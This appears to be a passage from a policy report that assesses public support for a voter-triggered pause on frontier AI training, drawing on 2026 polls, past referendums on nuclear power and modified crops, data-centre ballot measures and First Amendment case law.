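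Americans are also keener to slow AI down than to stop it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few of the 2,051 adults surveyed from 16–18 September thought AI should be stopped completely. Nearly half of Americans chose a pause in the Public First poll from the same week, but that poll offered only a pause or continued development, so anyone who wanted a slowdown had to choose between them. The specimen clause has the same limitation, because it lets voters suspend training but not set a slower pace. A ballot that also offered a slowdown might suit more voters.

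### If China carries on

Voters usually still favour caution when told that China might continue developing AI, according to several pollsters' results, although opponents of a pause often predict that this would change voters' minds. According to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, about eight in ten registered voters in December 2025 preferred careful development to rapid development that would keep the country ahead of rivals such as China. However, the question didn't say that careful development would mean losing that lead, so respondents may have hoped to have both.

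Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that Change Research told 2,702 registered voters in April that stricter regulation might cede America's lead to China, and a majority still preferred the stricter rules. Dima (2026), in *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie*, reports that 53 per cent of Public First's respondents in Canada and Britain would accept falling behind other countries for the sake of safety. This is a smaller sacrifice for them than for Americans, since neither Canada nor Britain leads in frontier AI.

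Trump's voters were much more divided. Dima reports that 44 per cent of them wanted a pause and 40 per cent wanted development to continue. Nearly half said the United States should not let other countries overtake it, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

The conflict is clearest in the CBS poll, where most Americans wanted AI development to slow down but most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. A voter could want both if she thought America's lead was large enough to give some of it up, or if she expected China to slow down too.

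An international agreement would resolve the conflict, but Americans are not especially keen on one. In a May poll by Fox News (2026), 51 per cent wanted to coordinate AI rules with other countries and 49 per cent preferred to act alone. When the AI Policy Institute presented arguments for and against shared international safety standards, 55 per cent were in favour and 26 per cent opposed. It is also easier for voters to support shared standards than to accept foreign inspectors in American data centres.

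### Whether opinion would survive a debate

Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, considers the Public First results an example of "techno-panic". Chilson noted, according to Dima, that in every country except Spain, at least a third of respondents rarely or never used AI. He thinks most people have heard frightening stories about AI but haven't felt its benefits, and that experience will eventually reduce their fear.

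The evidence is mixed on whether people become less cautious about AI as they use it more. In 2023, 72 per cent of American voters wanted to slow AI down and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up, according to a poll described in Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. Use has grown enormously since then, yet answers to a different question in October 2026 were similar. Fox found that voters under 30 were three times as likely as those over 65 to use AI monthly, but were also more likely to favour caution. The AI Policy Institute, however, found that voters under 35 were the least concerned age group.

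People can benefit from AI and still think it harms society. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October survey in which half of Americans said AI was good for them personally, but 57 per cent said it was bad for society. More experience with chatbots might not change the views of people who find them useful but worry about other people's jobs.

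Debate might also reduce support because a pause would not address what most people fear. In the same survey, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems and 65 per cent a high risk of many lost jobs, but only 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction. During a pause, employers could still use existing models to replace workers. Once a campaign made this clear, voters worried about jobs might prefer a tax or a retraining programme. Voters worried about hacking would have more reason to keep supporting a pause, because stronger models would probably be better at hacking.

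Researchers at the University of Maryland measured Americans' support for one AI policy, a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, after they had considered arguments on both sides. These weapons can select and attack targets without a human decision. Between 60 and 64 per cent found the arguments against the treaty convincing, including the argument that it could give an advantage to enemies who used such weapons. Between 74 and 81 per cent found the arguments in favour convincing, and in the end 74 per cent supported the treaty.

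This is encouraging for advocates of a pause, because respondents supported a limit on AI even after reading a strong version of the argument about rivals. But a ban on killing machines would require ordinary people to give up much less than a pause on models that might help to develop medicines. The final figure of 74 per cent also can't show whether the arguments changed anyone's mind without a measurement taken beforehand. And reading arguments in private is easier than defending a view to strangers who disagree.

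### How much the issue counts in elections

People can want a slowdown without wanting to vote on one. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports a poll in which Democratic and Republican voters agreed that the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI. The poll was for a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, whose failed run for Congress the AI industry had opposed. Offering billionaires as the alternative made the public an easy choice. A 2025 Fox poll on who should oversee AI did not include a public vote among the answers; 28 per cent chose the technology industry, 26 per cent state governments and 24 per cent Congress.

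The 1,502 voters in the Bores poll also ranked AI last of 13 issues. November's midterm exit polls seem to show much more interest, but their question did little to distinguish issues that decided votes from passing concerns. Townhall's *President Trump's 2024 Coalition Just Crumbled. The Exit Poll Numbers Are Stunning* (2026) gives preliminary figures from nearly 80,000 voters, 56 per cent of whom said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But 90 per cent said the same of government corruption, 89 per cent of the cost of living, 74 per cent of the Iran war and 73 per cent of immigration enforcement. On average, voters called nearly four of these five issues crucial or major.

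When voters had to choose a single most important issue, they most often chose the economy, followed by the state of democracy, according to CBS News (2026). AI probably mattered to many voters, but it is hard to say how many votes it changed because the election was also about prices, a war and an unpopular president.

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, argues in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026) that the voters who rejected data centres across the country also wanted a pause on AI itself. He cites polls in which most Americans, including 70 per cent of Democrats, supported American companies pausing on their own until Congress acted. Krueger is not a neutral observer, since he founded Evitable, a non-profit that warns about the dangers of AI, and wants an indefinite international moratorium.

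Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) offers evidence against his reading. It reports an August survey of 1,000 Americans about data centres, in which those opposed to having one nearby explained why in their own words. Environmental damage was the most common reason, at 28 per cent, followed by quality of life at 15 per cent. Only 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry, and 10 per cent mentioned utility bills.

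Answers to open-ended questions can understate a motive, because people tend to give the first reason that comes to mind. Someone who mentions water supplies may also fear superintelligence. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters thought AI did more harm than good and that these voters opposed data centres in their communities, while those who expected AI to help were more open to them. Krueger is therefore right that opposition to data centres is connected to views about AI. But a vote against a local data centre is weak evidence that the voter wants to stop AI training, and the polls he cites support his case better than the election does.

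Politicians seem to treat limiting data centres and pausing AI differently. In August, Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) described likely presidential candidates who backed limits on data centres but avoided endorsing Sanders's call to pause AI. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff, for example, declined to comment on a pause. Some politicians became bolder after the election. Krueger quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari, who wants a pause on advanced AI at the top of the Democratic agenda from the first day of the new Congress.

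Low interest wouldn't necessarily make the right useless. A petition under the specimen clause needs signatures from only 3 per cent of voters, and in a referendum people would vote on AI separately from prices and wars. But people who mildly favour a pause might not bother to vote, and the clause requires approval from at least 30 per cent of registered voters.

### A study that would test it

A deliberative poll could show much more about the public's view of a pause than another survey. Organisers question a random sample, give them balanced briefings and time for discussion, and then ask the same questions again. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) warns that AI summaries of a discussion can make people seem to agree more than they do, so the organisers should rely on private questionnaires.

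The question should describe a specific pause, such as the twelve-month suspension in the specimen clause. The briefing would have to state the drawbacks, including possible delays to new medicines, lost investment and the risk of a sudden leap in capabilities when training resumed. ITIF could write the case against a pause and Krueger the case for one. Where experts disagree about a number, such as the chance of extinction or the deaths caused by a year's delay, participants should see the range of estimates and the reasons they differ.

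Suppose 2,000 people take part in a study of public support for a pause. Half would deliberate in groups of about ten. The other half would only answer the questionnaires, to show how much opinion moved because of the news rather than the deliberation. Organisers would tell a randomly chosen half of the people in each condition that China had agreed to an inspected pause, and tell the rest that China would continue. They would also ask everyone to choose between the pause and current law, and between the pause and a licensing law whose guardrails might fail. A final questionnaire six months later would show whether any change in opinion had lasted.

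The organisers should preregister the study by publishing the questions, the main comparison and the standard for success before collecting any data. Otherwise, a sponsor could try several wordings and announce only the most favourable result. A reasonable standard would be that more than half of those who deliberated, counting the undecided as not in favour, still preferred the pause to current law even if China continued developing AI.

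With these numbers, the study could detect a difference of about five points between people who deliberated and people who didn't. Among those who deliberated, it could detect a difference of about eight points between the two versions of China's behaviour. It could miss smaller effects, because members of a discussion group influence one another and so provide less information than the same number of separate individuals. It would clearly detect a shift as large as the 42 points in the AI Policy Institute's poll.

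If people supported a pause only when China also paused, advocates would have good evidence of support for a treaty, but little reason to expect voters to use a national veto without one. If people preferred the pause to current law but not to licensing, Congress could satisfy many of them by passing a licensing law. Repeating the study in India, and in China if participants could answer safely, would show whether the case for a shared slowdown appeals to people outside the West.

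## What happened when the public voted on a technology

A study like that could show what people think after a debate, but not what happens after a technology is stopped. The best evidence of what happens then comes from other technologies. Voters and city councils have stopped genetic experiments, nuclear power stations, genetically modified crops and data centres. They made some of those decisions nearly 50 years ago.

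| Place and date | What people decided on | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976–77 | A pause on some genetic experiments | A council pause of about seven months, then permission with safeguards |
| Austria, November 1978 | Opening a finished nuclear reactor | 50.5% against |
| Oregon, November 1980 | No new nuclear plant without a waste repository and a public vote | 53.2% for |
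| Italy, November 1987 | Repealing three laws that helped nuclear power | 72–81% for |
| Switzerland, November 2005 | A five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops | 55.7% for |
| Italy, June 2011 | Repealing the plan for new nuclear plants | 94% for |
| Ten US states, November 2026 | 41 local measures on data centres | 40 decided for limits |

### Seven months in Cambridge

In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists insert genes from one species into another. The mayor of Cambridge feared the research could cause a plague. That July the city council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for a three-month pause on experiments that needed the strictest containment, and it later extended the pause. Less risky experiments could continue.

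The city appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor, to decide whether the research could go ahead and on what terms. In January 1977 the board recommended allowing it under the federal safety guidelines, with some stricter local rules. The council wrote this into law in February without holding a referendum.

The pause ended because the board was required to answer a narrow question. The residents only had to agree on precautions, without anyone having to prove that the research was harmless, and that is a much easier condition to meet than scientific consensus.

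The feared plague never came, in Cambridge or anywhere else, and federal officials relaxed their guidelines within a few years. The Observer essay credits the city's clear rules with attracting the biotechnology companies that now fill Kendall Square. That probably overstates the rules' effect, because the companies wanted scientists from MIT, which is next door. But the pause didn't drive the industry away.

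### Votes in Austria, Italy and Switzerland

Austria's Zwentendorf reactor, on the Danube near Vienna, was complete when the government put its opening to a referendum on 5 November 1978. About 1,606,000 people voted against it and 1,577,000 in favour. The reactor would have started if 15,000 opponents, less than half a per cent of voters, had voted in favour instead.

Some of those opponents may have voted no to force out Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, whatever they thought of nuclear power, because he had hinted that he might resign if he lost. He lost but stayed in office, and won his largest majority the following year.

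The ballot concerned only one plant, but in December 1978 parliament banned nuclear power stations altogether, and in 1999 it made the ban part of constitutional law.

Austria still needed the electricity, so utilities built a coal-fired station nearby at Dürnrohr, and the country imports power from neighbours that run reactors. Coal causes far more deaths per unit of electricity than nuclear power, so the vote may well have led to more deaths. Many Austrians saw the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 as proof that they had been right, but the Soviet reactor had a very different design. Isar 1, a German reactor built to the same basic design as Zwentendorf, ran for about three decades without a serious accident.

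Italy held referendums on three nuclear power questions in 1987, eighteen months after Chernobyl. They concerned payments to towns that hosted plants, the state's power to choose a site when local authorities would not, and the national utility's part in nuclear projects abroad. None asked whether to close a reactor, because Italian referendums on ordinary laws can only repeal them. Voters repealed all three provisions. As in Austria, politicians treated a limited vote as a rejection of nuclear power as a whole, and the last Italian reactors closed by 1990.

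Silvio Berlusconi's government later passed a law to build new plants. A second referendum repealed it in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident. An Italian repeal counts only if more than half the electorate takes part, and about 55 per cent did. Of those who voted, 94 per cent backed repeal, so most supporters of nuclear power had evidently stayed at home. The specimen clause's 30 per cent requirement would give opponents of a pause the same incentive to stay at home. In 2025 another Italian government approved a draft law to bring nuclear power back.

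Both Italian votes followed a disaster in another country, and fresh fear presumably enlarged the majorities. The specimen clause would also cause votes to be held soon after an accident, because a regulator's report that a model had escaped would trigger a ballot within 90 days, almost exactly the time between Fukushima and the second Italian vote. People would be paying attention, but specialists might not have finished explaining the accident by then.

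On 27 November 2005, Swiss voters approved a true pause, which stopped farmers from growing genetically modified crops commercially for five years but allowed research to continue. Only about 42 per cent of the electorate took part, so the 55.7 per cent who voted yes made up about 23 per cent of the electorate, too few to pass the specimen clause's 30 per cent test.

The government used the time to fund a national research programme, which reported in 2012 that it had found no particular danger to health or the environment from modified plants. By then parliament had extended the ban, and it has kept extending it, most recently to the end of 2030. The pause was originally set for five years and will have lasted 25 by that date, without a second popular vote.

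The Swiss ban continued despite reassuring scientific findings because danger was never the only reason for it. Many Swiss farmers want to sell food they can advertise as unmodified, and many shoppers want to buy it. A pause on AI could likewise continue after the safety reasons for it no longer held, if people had also voted for it to protect their jobs.

### Oregon's two conditions

Oregon's Measure 7 is the existing law closest to the *Statement on Superintelligence*, because it combines a technical condition with a public vote. It began as a citizens' petition, and voters approved it on 4 November 1980 by 608,412 to 535,049, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Measure 7, Voter Approval for Nuclear Waste Facilities Initiative (1980)*.

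A company that wants to build a nuclear plant in Oregon needs a site certificate from a state council. Before issuing one, the council must find that the federal government has licensed an adequate repository for the plant's high-level waste. *2017 ORS 469.595* (2017) requires "terminal disposition" of the waste, so storing it in casks beside the reactor isn't enough. If the council makes that finding and proposes to issue the certificate, voters must approve or reject the proposal at the next statewide general election, under Public.Law's *ORS 469.597*. Each new plant would need its own vote.

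The law also bars the state's utility commissioner from letting a utility borrow to build a nuclear plant until the council finds that a repository exists. The Oregon Attorney General's *Opinion No. 81-59* (1981) held that this restriction did not apply to Trojan, the state's one working reactor, or to plants that utilities financed in other states. Because the restriction depends only on the repository, a utility could borrow for an Oregon plant after the council's finding but before the public had voted on the plant. Voters might then face the kind of pressure that Austrians faced at Zwentendorf, where rejecting the plant meant writing off money already spent.

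That situation has never arisen, because the first condition remains unmet. McTeague (2025) noted in *Renewable energy, not nuclear, is the Oregon way* that there was still no repository for high-level waste. McTeague opposes nuclear power, but nobody disputes this point. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only candidate site in 1987. Nevada fought the plan for decades, and the Obama administration abandoned it in 2010.

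In 46 years, Oregonians have never voted on a plant under their own law. The law's technical condition has settled the matter every time, and meeting it depends on a federal decision that neither Oregon's voters nor its utilities control. Another state's refusal has held up that decision.

Measure 7 is more precise than the Statement, since it specifies what must exist and who must license it. That precision didn't help the people who wanted new reactors in Oregon, because they had no means of meeting the condition. AI developers could at least pay for safety research, but they couldn't make scientists agree, and without that agreement the public would never get to vote. A drafter could let voters waive the technical condition after a certain number of years. That would restore voters' power to decide, but people who lost the vote would then face the risk that the condition was supposed to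 reduce.

Two other states adopted similar rules. Montana's voters decided in 1978 that any new nuclear plant would need approval in a statewide vote, and Massachusetts voters did the same in 1982. Neither state has held a vote on a new plant. Montana's legislature repealed its law in 2021 without a public vote, and Governor Maura Healey of Massachusetts proposed a repeal in 2025.

A prior consent rule may deter companies from applying, because few would spend years preparing a project that one vote could block. But American utilities had largely stopped ordering reactors by 1980, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected, so these laws probably prevented very little building in their first 25 years. They are only now being seriously tested, because data centres have revived interest in nuclear power.

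Oregon's legislators have been more cautious about repeal than Montana's. A 2021 bill would have removed both conditions. A 2023 bill, described in an Oregon Legislature summary, and another in 2025 would have sent the repeal to voters. Willamette Week's *Ballot Initiative Would Pave Way for Rebirth of Nuclear Power in Oregon* (2025) reports a citizens' petition with the same aim. Both conditions were still in the state's code in June 2026. Measure 7 is an ordinary statute, so legislators could repeal it themselves, but many seem reluctant to overrule a popular vote, even one from 1980.

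New Jersey had a waste rule with much the same effect, but its legislature had made the rule and could drop it more easily. It did so in April 2026, as electricity prices were rising. According to Fox 5 NY's *NJ lifts 50-year block on new nuclear power plants*, lawmakers called the rule "an obsolete and artificial barrier" and replaced it with a requirement for modern storage. No repository had opened there either; the block ended because politicians changed the condition for lifting it.

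Opponents of Measure 7 had warned in the official voters' pamphlet that new plants would go to neighboring Washington instead. That mostly did not happen. Washington already had plans for five large reactors but finished only one, after cost overruns and one of the biggest municipal bond defaults in American history, according to Spokane Public Radio's *Nuclear power ventures heat up around Washington state* (2026). The prediction may still come true, since Amazon is paying to study four small reactors at Richland, on the site of one of the unfinished plants.

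Oregonians were much less willing to close Trojan, the reactor they already had, and rejected ballot measures against it in 1986, 1990 and 1992. The plant shut soon after the last vote because its cracked steam tubes were too expensive to repair. In 1988, Massachusetts voters also refused to close their working plants. Voters in both states were more willing to forbid something new than to give up something they were using. If voters treated AI the same way, they would be more likely to support a pause on training than a recall of models they rely on.

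### Data centres on the ballot

The votes most closely connected to AI took place on 3 November 2026. Voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local measures, according to Ballotpedia's count of 6 November, cited in *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026). They approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped them.

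Other counts differ. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* gives 45 measures, and WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* gives 47. Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) reports at least 50 for the whole year. Counting is difficult partly because it requires deciding which measures to include. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) includes voter-approval rules "written to stop a data center", and identifying these requires a judgement about motive.

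The headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) exaggerates, because few of the measures were complete bans. Greenwood's *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (2026) breaks down the 27 that passed. The Ohio examples and their unofficial results come from WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

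| Type of measure | Number passed | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full ban | 5 | Granville, Ohio (82% in favour) |
| Partial ban, often above a power limit | 12 | Trenton, Ohio: nothing over 25 megawatts (80%) |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Towns in Maine |
| Statement of opposition | 2 | Communities in Illinois |
| Voter approval, zoning or other rules | 5 | Grove City, Ohio (54.6%) |

Grove City's measure will require citywide voter approval before any development can go ahead if it covers at least 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts or uses more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. In April, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, had approved a similar requirement for large tax-subsidy districts by 2,710 votes to 1,371, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*.

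The 25-megawatt limit works like a compute threshold, since it exempts ordinary data centres but covers the huge ones that AI companies want. It has a similar weakness. In advice to developers, the National Law Review (2026) notes critics' complaints that the figure has no clear technical basis and is hard to measure.

Ottawa, Kansas, did the most to protect its decision from officials. Almost 72 per cent of voters approved a ten-year ban on data centres above 25 megawatts. O'Shea Becker reports in *Citizen-led effort ends in landslide win for Ottawa hyperscale data center ban* that voters can amend or repeal the ban during those ten years but the city commission can't. In Hohfeld's terms, the voters have a power and a temporary immunity. The New Republic describes a ten-year Kansas ban, with the same protection, on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Governing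 reports that Monterey Park, California, passed a ban in June that future councils cannot overturn.

Residents often had to fight their own officials to get a vote. Courts had to order the measures onto the ballot in Ottawa and Trenton, and in Emporia, another Kansas city, as KSHB 41's *Can Kansas voters block data centers* reports. In Mason, Michigan, opponents of a data-centre ordinance collected signatures for a referendum, but the council repealed the ordinance, so no vote took place. The mayor pointed out that the council could "re-enact it at the next meeting". A right to pause AI would need a rule to stop officials from avoiding a vote by repealing a measure and then re-enacting it.

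### Bills, water and land

These votes were only partly about AI. WVXU's environment reporter found that Ohioans worried most about electricity bills, followed by noise, pollution, water and secretive local officials. An organiser in Florida told Mother Jones that people on their doorsteps nearly always brought up utility bills and data centres. In the August survey, too, few opponents of a nearby data centre gave distrust of AI as their reason.

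Some campaigners expressly accepted data centres. Jessica Christopher, who wrote the ban in Ottawa, Kansas, suggested putting a 25-megawatt centre there, another in Osawatomie and another in Paola, so that no town had to carry the whole burden. She probably did not want to stop AI development, since her proposal would have provided computers for it.

The voters also had unusually little to lose. A town that rejects a data center gives up some tax revenue and a few jobs, but it avoids the noise and perhaps higher bills, and its residents can still use ChatGPT. This may be why the margins were so large, averaging 49 percentage points according to Trish (2026), in *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities*. The Austrian and Oregon votes, which were about the voters' own electricity supply, were far closer. A statewide or national vote to suspend frontier training would probably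 look more like those.

The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a measure by 325 to 105. Harwood had more at stake, because a multibillion-dollar data centre was already being built there and town leaders argued that new restrictions would cost the community revenue. The measure would only have added reviews and a public hearing for future large projects of any kind, so the result is weak evidence of how Harwood would have voted on a ban.

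Money seems to have mattered less than critics of referendums fear. Data Center Resistance, a group opposed to the projects, told Mother Jones that technology companies and their allies had outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. That figure may be much too high, but the better-funded side lost nearly everywhere. But voters can see a building site and read an electricity bill for themselves, whereas they would depend far more on advertisements to form a view of a training run.

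### Projects already under way

Most of the new limits will not stop projects that already have permits. In Trenton, the clearest case, the developer Prologis is building a 250-megawatt data centre, ten times the size the new limit allows. The city approved the project in December 2025, and Prologis says it has spent $42.3 million. Nine days after the vote, Prologis sued the city, arguing that the ban can't lawfully apply to a project with permits. WCPO's *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions* (2026) reports that work on the site has continued.

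The city says it will defend the ban, but residents doubt this because it had sided with Prologis to keep the measure off the ballot, and its council had offered residents financial benefits that would take effect only if the ban failed. The residents have asked to join the case, according to WVXU's *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban after developer’s challenge* (2026). Their situation shows why a clause that lets any resident enforce a stop is useful.

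Refusing a project late can also be expensive. The developer Thor Equities sued Urbana, Ohio, in June after the city changed its rules, and has offered the city $50 million to settle the case and let the company build. If Urbana rejects the offer and loses in court, it could owe more than $100 million in damages, according to WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026). Urbana's voters have since banned data centres above 7.5 megawatts, and nobody yet knows how the ban will affect the case.

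Voters in Piqua, Ohio, also recalled three city commissioners in November, each by at least 70 per cent. The commissioners had approved a $1 billion data centre for Meta through an emergency vote, which let them skip the usual three readings. It's unclear whether even the new ban will affect Meta's project.

Frontier developers would have much the same advantage over a public veto as Prologis has in Trenton. A company that expected a ballot could start its largest training run early and argue that it had relied on the existing law. The specimen clause addresses this by forbidding developers to "start or continue" frontier training during a suspension. Measure 7's drafters did the opposite when they exempted Trojan, and the exemption probably made their measure easier to pass.

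### How stops end

Of these stops, only Cambridge's ended because the body in charge had examined the danger and was satisfied. Montana's and New Jersey's ended when legislators lost patience with rules about four or five decades old. The Austrian ban, Measure 7 and the Swiss crop moratorium remain in force. This record supports the warning that temporary stops tend to become permanent.

An expiry date didn't prevent this in Switzerland, because parliament could extend the pause whenever it was about to lapse. The specimen clause has the same gap. It forbids the legislature to repeal or narrow the voters' power, but it doesn't stop legislators from prolonging a suspension by ordinary law. A drafter who wants a pause to end on time should reserve every extension to the voters and require someone to report on the danger before the pause expires, as the Cambridge board did.

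A temporary pause can end when its supporters said it would. In 1990 Swiss voters approved a ten-year moratorium on new nuclear plants. It expired on schedule, and in 2003 they rejected another. They did ban new plants in 2017, but in a separate vote more than a decade later.

When voters stopped a technology, some of the work moved elsewhere or was replaced. Austria burned coal and bought foreign electricity, and farmers in other countries kept planting modified crops. With data centres, the first effect may be on prices. The National Law Review expects existing centres to face less new competition and perhaps charge higher rents, much as Jacobin predicted for a national moratorium. Ohio campaigners are trying to put a statewide limit of 25 megawatts on the 2027 ballot to keep developers from moving to the next town. Enforcement would be harder if AI training moved abroad.

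Only some of the fears behind these votes have proved justified. Gene-splicing caused no epidemic, and modified crops have not harmed the people who eat them. Nuclear accidents did happen, and the reactors that melted down at Fukushima were boiling-water reactors like Zwentendorf's, though of an older design. Oregon's voters rightly doubted that the government would find a permanent home for nuclear waste, although the waste has done little harm in temporary storage. It's too early to judge the fears about data centres.

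People can judge whether voters' fears were justified because other places went ahead with the technology. Swiss scientists could study genetically modified crops that American farmers had grown for years, and Austrians could watch German reactors. Such comparisons are possible when a mistake harms only one region. If a superintelligence could escape human control everywhere at once, nobody could safely wait to see how another country's experiment turned out. Past false alarms are therefore a weaker argument against a pause on superintelligence than against a ban on a new crop.

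The cases are also a poor sample, because people remember votes that stopped something. Californians rejected strict limits on nuclear power by about two to one in 1976, and Swiss voters turned down a broad ban on genetic engineering by a similar margin in 1998. Including such votes would make the public look less eager to stop new technologies. Every technology here also needed a local site, such as a laboratory, a field or a reactor, so voters could stop it where they lived. An Ohio town can keep a data centre off its land, but AI companies can still train their models in another state.

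## Whether courts would uphold such a right

Ohio's towns limited data centres by using their power to regulate land use, which American courts have accepted for a century. It is less certain that courts would uphold a state law suspending AI training, because no court has ruled on such a law. A developer could argue that training is protected speech, that voters can't lawfully hold the power to suspend it, that federal law overrides the state's, or that the state must pay for the developer's losses.

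### Whether training is speech

The First Amendment forbids American governments to abridge freedom of speech, and courts have applied it to films, video games and some software. The best-known software case is the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999). Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the State Department told him he needed an export licence because the program was a munition. Two of the three appeal judges sided with him. They considered source code, the human-readable text of a program, to be expression even though it could also run a computer, because cryptographers used it to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations.

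The opinion no longer binds any court. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case, the government loosened its rules before the rehearing, and in 2003 a judge held that Bernstein had no standing to sue. Other appeals courts have treated code as speech, but with limits. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit let the government restrict a program that unlocked DVDs because of what the program did.

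The reasoning in *Bernstein* does not fit a frontier model well, because nobody can read billions of weights as an explanation of anything. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech. Training is even further from speech, since it is the computation that produces the weights.

Developers have a better argument when they rely on the choices they make in training a model. *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem*, published by the American free-speech group FIRE, argues that the First Amendment protects a developer's expressive choices about training data and fine-tuning. A rule on what a model may learn would interfere with those choices, but a limit on total computation mostly would not, because a developer below the limit could still use any text and give the model any opinions.

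Developers could reply that governments can also silence people by restricting their tools. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink, which fell mostly on a few large publishers. A compute threshold would also fall on a few large companies, so the comparison is plausible. But the state would limit those companies because of what their models can do, not because they publish.

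Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge declined at an early stage to hold that it was. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* notes that the judge let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the question, according to *The Listener’s First Amendment*. In August another federal judge held that personalised social-media feeds were not the platforms' own speech, as Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts* reports. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) mocks the idea that words strung together might not be speech. Even if chatbot output is speech, suspending training would not take any existing model away from its users.

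### A limit on conduct

Courts are more lenient towards a rule on conduct, even if it makes some speech harder. The test comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), which FIRE's *What can burning a draft card teach us about agentic AI?* applies to AI. David O'Brien burned his draft card to protest against the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction because the government was punishing him for destroying the card, whatever his message. Under this test, a rule on conduct must be within the government's powers, serve a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and restrict speech no more than that interest requires.

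Courts would probably uphold a suspension of training above 10²⁷ operations. Keeping AI under human control is a substantial interest, and the number of operations doesn't depend on the content of a model's output. Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?* described a similar hypothetical cap after the 2023 pause letter and predicted that its defenders would argue that it targeted computation, not expression. A developer's best reply would be that mandatory safeguards could protect the public without stopping training. The specimen clause's twelve-month limit would help the state answer that argument.

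The campaign could undermine this defence. If the measure's text complained that chatbots were politically biased, a judge might conclude that voters wanted to suppress opinions, and therefore apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. Elon Musk's company xAI tried a similar argument against a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, report that the judge rejected the argument because the remarks about bias came from a supporter's testimony, not from legislators or the statute. xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

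That appeal could also affect the information voters receive. Courts have usually tolerated laws that require plain facts about a product, and the specimen clause's 60-day notice of a training run requires little more. They are stricter when a law makes a company give an opinion. The Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online services report the risks their products posed to children. A rule forcing developers to publish their own estimates of the chance of catastrophe could fail for the same reason. The regulator could publish its own estimates instead, because the First Amendment doesn't restrict what the government itself says.

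Requiring permission is legally riskier than imposing a flat stop. The judges in *Bernstein* relied on a Supreme Court rule that a government may not require a permit for speech if an official can refuse it for any reason, even where the government could ban that manner of speaking outright. A permit scheme must set a short deadline, allow prompt review in court and make the government prove its case. Under a prior consent rule, developers would have to wait for a ballot, persuade the voters and accept a refusal without reasons. If courts held that training was speech, they would almost certainly strike down such a rule, but they might uphold a suspension that applied equally to everyone.

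### Whether voters may hold the power

In *City of Eastlake v. Forest City Enterprises* (1976), a property company wanted to build a high-rise block of flats on eight acres of industrial land in Eastlake, Ohio. While its application was pending, residents amended the city charter so that any change of land use approved by the council also needed 55 per cent of the vote in a referendum. The council approved the company's proposed change of land use, but it failed in the referendum. The company argued that the city had given voters regulatory power without standards to guide them.

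The Supreme Court ruled for the city by six votes to three. It reasoned that a legislature has to guide an agency when it delegates power to it. Here there was no delegation, because legislative power comes from the voters and Ohio's constitution reserved this part of it to them. The company could still have challenged an arbitrary result. The dissenters thought it unfair to decide a single owner's application by popular vote, and the same objection would apply to a ballot on one company's training run.

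The Court has been much less willing to let private neighbours decide. In *Eubank v. City of Richmond* (1912), it struck down an ordinance that let the owners of two thirds of the property on a street set how far back from the street their neighbours had to build. In *Seattle Title Trust Co. v. Roberge* (1928), it struck down a rule requiring a home for elderly poor people to get consent from the owners of two thirds of the property within 400 feet. Those owners answered to nobody and could refuse for selfish reasons. A law that let a committee of AI developers decide whether a rival may train would have the same defect.

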